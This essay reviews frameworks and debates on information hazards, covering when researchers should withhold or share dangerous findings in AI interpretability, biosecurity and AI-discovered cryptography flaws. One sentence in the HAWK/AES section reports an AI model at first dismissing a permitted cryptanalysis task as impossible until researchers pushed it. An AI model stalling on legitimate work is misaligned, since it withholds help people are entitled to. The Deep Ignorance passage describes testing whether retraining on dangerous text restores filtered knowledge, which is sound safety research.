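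The last three responses are the most drastic. A researcher can drop the work, for example because it would advance unsafe AI systems more than it advanced safety. The researcher can also monitor whether others are doing the same work, by checking published papers and asking around in vague terms, and then warn them or alert the authorities. The most extreme response is to make others less likely to reach the idea, by destroying notes and no longer recommending the work that inspired it. Both monitoring and discouraging others can draw attention to what the researcher wants to hide, which may be why Aird and Shovelain insist on vague and careful questions.

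Two further responses could count as either information-related or implementation-related. One is to develop countermeasures. The biology student could look for ways to repair the weakness in the health system, with help from a few carefully chosen people. Where an easy defence is possible, Shevlane and Dafoe's framework favours this response most. The other is to improve the groups that might discover or use the information. In the post's example, an AI policy researcher tries to make some policymakers more altruistic, competent and discreet before telling them anything. That seems far too slow for most decisions about a particular finding, though it could make sense as a long-term project.

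### Choosing among the responses

Aird and Shovelain admit that they give no clear guidelines for choosing a response and haven't clearly integrated their ideas with other people's. They hoped to return to both problems, but Convergence Analysis doesn't seem to have done so in any general way. Its series page, *Information hazards and downside risks*, lists the five posts and no sequel. The June post on attitudes to downside risk doesn't match situations to responses.

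Convergence Analysis later turned to other subjects. Its *Convergence 2024 Impact Review* describes work on AI scenarios, AI governance and public awareness, but gives no guidance on information hazards. LessWrong's *Convergence Analysis (org)* lists some of the group's posts up to April 2025. The closest of these to such guidance is a 2023 article about a single field.

In *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, Mckernon and Shovelain (2023) discuss research into how AI models reach their outputs, which can make the models both safer and more powerful. They suggest choosing a safer topic or a safer part of the field, or continuing cautiously if confident that the work will do more good than harm. They consider it safer to study an AI's values than its plans, because developers could use knowledge of its plans to improve its planning. They also think it safer to make AI understandable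 to people than to other AI systems. The 2020 post lacks such specific advice, but the advice mostly concerns what to study. They give only a short summary of what to share and with whom, and refer readers to a post from outside the group.

In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and LawrenceC recommend being cautious by default and choosing an audience based on how much a result could advance AI capabilities compared with safety. They would first share a fundamental insight into how neural networks work with a few trusted people in a private document. Further evidence for a known result carries very little risk and can go to everyone. For results between these extremes, researchers can post on a specialist forum, where more of the readers care about safety, before submitting to a conference. Their main evidence of harm is that two papers on improving AI capabilities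 cited one piece of interpretability research as a core motivation, which shows that the effect is real but not that it is large.

Hobbhahn and LawrenceC also collected other researchers' opinions, two of which are reasons against developing information and then keeping it secret. Stephen Casper thinks that if work is too risky to publish, it may often be better not to do it at all. Neel Nanda likewise thinks that choosing what to research matters more than deciding whether to publish, and that newcomers worry far too much about the latter. If they are right, researchers should usually apply the 2020 test before a project begins, when they can drop it with little wasted work and have no results that could leak.

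The most detailed procedure is in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026), which comes from outside Convergence Analysis. Navaie proposes four levels of disclosure, most of which closely match responses in the 2020 post.

| Navaie's level | What researchers release | Closest response in the 2020 post |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Code, data where the law allows, and results | Share the information |
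| Public with redactions | The same material without dangerous prompts, model weights or details of attacks | Share part of the information |
| Controlled access | Sensitive material, for vetted outsiders only | Share it with some people |
| Delayed release | A notice that the material exists and why it is secret, with the material to follow when the risks fall | Develop it, but don't share it yet |

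A committee of at least three people must agree to each restriction. It normally includes the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert. The committee must record who could misuse the material and how, the likelihood and severity of the harm, what could reduce it, which level of disclosure applies, and when someone will review the decision. The members' names go into a public log. Anyone can challenge the restriction, which is then reconsidered by a new committee. At least half of the new committee's members must have taken no part in the original decision.

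Aird and Shovelain leave it to the individual to work out who decides. Assigning the decision to a committee answers that question and reduces the risk that one person's misjudgement settles the matter. But the required record has no entry for the benefits of publication, so the committee could document a serious danger and restrict a finding that would have done more good than harm. The public log omits the content but shows the type of material withheld, which may be the most dangerous part for some idea and attention hazards. The four levels also apply only to existing results, so they don't help a researcher who is deciding whether to begin.

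### How people used the posts

Nonlinear's 2021 reading list is the clearest example of an organisation using the posts. Corey Wood compiled it during a summer internship because Nonlinear wanted to understand information hazards before it launched projects. The list summarises the potency and rarity test and the nine information-related responses, but leaves out countermeasures and efforts to improve the groups that might use the information. It also covers the posts on memetic downside risks and on attitudes to harm. Wood comments on the option of sharing information with some people, asking how anyone should choose them and whether this would create unequal access, which the 2020 post does not answer.

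Other signs of influence are smaller. One reader of *What are information hazards?* planned to make it their main recommendation for explaining the concept. Aird also edited the EA Forum's *Information hazard* entry, whose opening sentence had not specified that the information must be true, and replaced that sentence with Bostrom's definition. Under the post with the test, another reader suggested that groups borrow from government rules for classified information, with one person in charge of classification and the same procedures for everyone at each level. These examples show that people read the posts and used them to teach others, but not that any researcher ran the test and then changed a decision about what to publish.

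## The cases for more secrecy and for more openness

The potency and rarity test lets a researcher share a dangerous idea that many people already have or would soon find. Gregory Lewis and Kevin Esvelt, who work on preventing the misuse of biology, give reasons to think this is often too permissive. Other writers think people who study catastrophic risks already keep too much to themselves. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who study existential risk, object to the influence such a small community has over decisions that affect everyone.

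### More caution

Lewis, Millett and colleagues argue in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018) that the danger of an easy idea depends on who might misuse it. If the likely attackers are few and highly capable, they probably know it already, so defenders have more to gain from its publication. If the likely attackers are numerous and unskilled, publicity is riskier, because many of them would never have thought of the idea. Suppose 1,000 people want to do harm and each has a 1% chance of thinking of a method. About ten will think of it, but if news coverage brings it to 300 of them, about thirty times as many will know it, even though a specialist would have called it obvious.

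In comments that Nonlinear quotes, Lewis writes that "a typical criminal or terrorist is no mastermind", and that most of the danger may come from the general idea. Seeing that something could be misused can be harder than working out how. If so, the common compromise of publishing an idea without its technical details reveals the more dangerous part. Lewis expects most of the benefit of disclosure to come from telling the few people who can do something about the problem.

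This worry has historical precedents. According to Lewis and colleagues, the public rejection of biological weapons in the Geneva protocols suggested to Japan that Western powers thought such weapons were useful, and Japan went on to develop and use them. American concern about bioterrorism later prompted al-Qaeda to start its own programme. Both cases involved attention hazards, since the harm came from a sign that other people took these weapons seriously.

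Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, extends the argument to information that is already public. Each citation of a dangerous paper seems nearly harmless, but together the citations make scattered technical details easy for anyone to find. He calls this a tragedy of the commons, and he deliberately mentions such material without citing it. The rarity test could easily miss this harm because it covers one disclosure at a time, and each one adds almost nothing.

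But Esvelt thinks scientists already hide their plans too much, for fear that rivals will publish first, so other experts hear about a dangerous experiment only when it is over. He wants researchers to submit their plans for review before they start. The review would be public in low-risk fields and confidential for work such as synthesising viruses that infect mammals.

Esvelt's group followed a version of this advice with gene drives, which spread engineered changes through wild populations. It consulted experts before publishing, and they agreed that misuse would be difficult because a gene drive spreads slowly, is easy to detect and can be overwritten by another. Esvelt also proposes an implementation-related response, checking nearly all commercial DNA orders against a secret list of dangerous sequences. Experts who added to the list would not know what the others had added. In 2018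 about 20% of the market went unscreened, and he estimated that a subsidy of about $500 million a year would make screened DNA much cheaper than unscreened DNA.

### More openness

Crawford, Adamson and Ladish write in *Bioinfohazards* that, to a newcomer, this caution looks like experts telling people to stay away from the subject without being able to explain why, because the explanation might be dangerous. The cry of "Info hazard!", they write, "shuts down discussion by fiat". They accept that sharing information can do harm, but they also list drawbacks of secrecy. A closed research culture slows progress, people who see only their own part of a project lose sight of its purpose, and talented people and funders avoid a field that looks empty.

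Bad ideas may also last longer in secret because fewer people criticise them. An essay in Nonlinear's reading list argues that such harms build up slowly, as insiders no longer have to justify their decisions to outsiders, settle technical disputes by politics, and tolerate more waste. It also argues that organisations keep secrecy up for too long because its gains are easier to see. Corey Wood, who compiled the list, points out that the essay gives no examples, and asks why private companies that develop products in secret don't fail in the same way.

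Another argument on the list is that defenders need to know about every risk, while an attacker needs technical knowledge of only one, so general discussion without technical details should help defenders more. This is most persuasive if so much dangerous detail is already public that a little more makes no difference, a premise Lewis firmly rejects. His alternative is to tell the right people privately, but somebody has to know in advance who they are, and an outsider with a useful idea never gets the chance to offer it.

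Biosecurity experts also disagree. In 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers*, one wants to discuss threats more openly to reduce them, while another recommends handling information sensitively to support diplomacy.

### Who should decide

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) criticise the dominant outlook in the study of existential risk. They describe it as a combination of total utilitarianism (the view that people should maximise total well-being), transhumanism (the view that there is value in moving beyond the present human form) and a strong version of longtermism. Few people hold all three views. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of views that includes utilitarianism. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular view may be correct, but think relying on one alone is risky. They call for more diverse approaches and for democratic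 deliberation.

Their criticism matters for the 2020 framework because any estimate of harm depends on values. They point out that Bostrom's original definition of existential risk covers a future in which people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress. Someone who considers that future a catastrophe has a much stronger reason to publish findings that speed up technology than someone who would be content with it. Consulting trusted colleagues won't correct for this if they all share the same values.

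A public assembly can't debate a secret finding without learning it. It could still set rules in advance, for example on which harms count, who sits on a review committee and when a restriction expires. Experts would then judge individual cases. The democratic objection therefore seems stronger against the lasting policies of journals, funders and companies than against a researcher who must decide this week.

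### Whether one person can judge rarity

In January 2018 a team led by the Canadian virologist David Evans published its synthesis of horsepox, an apparently extinct relative of smallpox, as a step towards a safer smallpox vaccine. Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether this was a case of the unilateralist's curse. Experts also disagreed about how much the paper added to what people already knew:

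- A committee on research with potential for misuse at the journal's publisher, PLOS, found no new information that specifically enabled the creation of smallpox. Thiel (2018), in *Synthetic viruses*, agreed, because other researchers had already reported the individual steps.
- DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall, in *Biosecurity implications for the synthesis of horsepox, an orthopoxvirus*, concluded that such work would remain technically difficult after publication, which limits who could misuse it.
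- According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, scientists had considered this kind of synthesis infeasible, and many molecular biologists could carry out the published method.
- Esvelt thought the possibility was hardly a secret among synthetic biologists, but that most people would not have made the connection until news articles explained it.

Some of these answers are compatible because they are about different things. The individual steps were common knowledge among specialists, the demonstration that those steps worked together on this type of virus was new, and public awareness was low. But the experts also seem to disagree about how many people could repeat the work. If they can't agree on that even with the finished paper to read, a single researcher is unlikely to judge it reliably before publication.

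AI makes the judgement even harder. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that was a candidate for a US standard designed to withstand quantum computers. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. The model Claude Mythos Preview found the weakness in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The researcher who supervised it had a background in theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert in the relevant mathematics, and mostly helped with project management. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduces the expected computation needed to recover a secret key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million, but larger versions remain impractical to attack.

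This weakness would have seemed very rare to anyone judging by human effort, but people with a comparable model and enough money might have found it within days. Estimates based on human effort can therefore greatly overstate how long secrecy would delay people with strong models, and so how much harm it would prevent.

They are less misleading about Lewis's unskilled attackers, who may have no such model or may never think of using one. Even Anthropic's researchers had to push Claude to look for a better attack on weakened versions of AES, a widely used cipher, because it at first dismissed the task as impossible. News that such a search has succeeded can therefore be an idea hazard, even if it leaves out the method.

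HAWK was an easy case for disclosure because nobody had deployed it and the review was meant to find flaws before deployment. Anthropic told the designers in June and published the attack on 28 July. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the designers confirmed it and withdrew HAWK the next day. Human experts had overlooked serious flaws before. In an earlier part of the same standardisation effort, researchers completely broke the candidate SIKE in an hour on a laptop, so two years without a known attack was not strong evidence that a discovery was far off.

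The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) describes a harder case that followed in December. The two companies separately found mathematical weaknesses in cryptography while testing unreleased models, and US agencies said the weaknesses affect some systems now in use. This suggests that such discoveries are not very rare among developers of the strongest models, even if they are rare elsewhere.

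A study could provide better evidence by asking researchers, before they publish, to predict how soon somebody else would make the same discovery, and then checking their predictions. Accurate predictions would support letting individuals apply the rarity test themselves. If others often made the same discovery within months, the case for long secrecy against capable attackers would be weaker. To change Lewis's mind about easy ideas, a study would have to show that unskilled people find them too.

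### Whether withholding works

Withholding information prevents harm only if the information is what an attacker lacks. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested a form of withholding on AI models by removing text about dual-use biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons, from the training data of language models with 6.9 billion parameters. Filtering reduced the models' knowledge of dangerous topics, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. Up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text largely failed to restore that knowledge. Filtering was more than ten times as resistant to such training as earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training.

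The filtered models could still use dangerous information if it was in the prompt, for example after a search tool retrieved it. Filtering therefore works best when the information is also hard to find online, which somewhat supports Esvelt's advice against citing it. The models were also small compared with leading systems. The attack on HAWK shows that a much stronger model can discover things that nobody has published, and filtering can't remove those from the training data.

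People may be held back by something other than a lack of information. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of virology tasks in a laboratory, one group with help from language models and the other with only the internet. Only 5.2% of the first group (about four people) and 6.6% of the second (about five) completed the core series. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. A later analysis of the pooled results estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

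Nearly everyone in both groups failed, so practical skill seems to be a larger obstacle for novices than a lack of instructions. Lewis and colleagues likewise describe unwritten know-how as an important barrier to misuse. But a trial with only about nine successes can't rule out a substantial effect, and AI models have improved a great deal since mid-2025. The trial also measured the effect of adding help to what was already public, not of taking information away.

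A more direct test would be to give one group a full description of a harmless but difficult procedure and another group a redacted version. If the first group did much better, advocates of openness would have to concede that withholding details protects people. If both groups did equally badly, Lewis and Esvelt would have less reason to hide technical details from novices and more reason to focus on controls on materials, such as DNA screening. The test would not settle Lewis's worry about general ideas, because both groups would already know what to attempt.

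### What secrecy costs

Lewis and colleagues, who are otherwise inclined to caution, describe one of the best-documented costs of secrecy. In 2013 researchers identified what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. A journal let them withhold the genetic sequence because no antitoxin was known, but this also severely limited the number of groups that could work on developing one. When other laboratories received samples of the bacteria, their results contradicted the claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins. Secrecy had made it harder to discover that the danger was smaller than it seemed. However, the correction came from sharing samples with a few laboratories, which fits Lewis's preference for limited disclosure better than full publication.

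The benefits of openness are also disputed. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that a modified mousepox virus had killed vaccinated mice, raising fears that someone could alter smallpox similarly. The Australian government thought publication was safer, largely because another group might otherwise create something dangerous without realising it. Some experts say the paper prompted work on drugs against smallpox, while others say it should never have been published. Lewis and colleagues think the case for publishing has to be stronger here than for the botulinum toxin, because a vaccine-resistant smallpox could threaten civilisation.

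Advocates of openness also warn of the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress information spreads it further. Censorship draws attention because it is interesting, suggests that the information is worth having, and offends people. Will Bradshaw, in a post that Nonlinear summarises, notes that most discussions of the effect rely on the same ten or so main examples. "We can see the numerator, but not the denominator", he writes, because successful suppression is rarely noticed. Ten failures would be alarming among 20 attempts but trivial among 10,000. Bradshaw's impression is that most attempts cause no large public reaction. Wood adds that the effect is unlikely if people control the information from the start, because there is then nothing to censor.

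The cryptography findings of late 2026 show that secrecy can partly fail even without censorship. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that on 16 November Anthropic shared drafts about a quantum attack on two encryption standards with independent cryptographers and the US government. By 28 November the press was reporting that AI companies were holding back major findings. *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) describes how speculation spread to RSA-2048, another widely used form of encryption, and how Germany's cybersecurity agency began examining claims that someone had broken it. The attack Anthropic published on 30 November was far too slow to threaten any real system.

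Two days later, the US warned about the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI had found in current cryptography. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies confirmed that the findings were theirs but named no algorithm and said they would not publish their methods. The public also received confusing signals, because the National Security Agency called the discoveries a significant threat, while in a joint statement it and two other agencies said they saw no immediate and widespread threat.

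Defenders still learned something useful, because the companies said that the official quantum-resistant standards were unaffected and that they would finish adopting those standards in the first half of 2027. This resembles the framework's option of sharing part of the information. It also illustrates Cremer and Kemp's concern, since two companies, in consultation with officials, decided what everyone else would learn and when. A new review group of 21 cryptographers assessed the attack published in November, but only a few people can check the findings that remain secret.

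The evidence comes from a few cases that became known because something went wrong or caused an argument. It leaves out successes that drew no attention and many of the harms, such as a defence that nobody built because the right person never heard of the problem. Journals, funders and governments could fill part of the gap by opening old records of everything they chose to restrict. If most of that information stayed secret and restricting it delayed no important defence, Crawford and colleagues would have less reason to worry. If outsiders usually found out anyway, or if secrecy often protected mistakes like the one about botulinum toxin, Lewis and Esvelt would have reason to restrict less.
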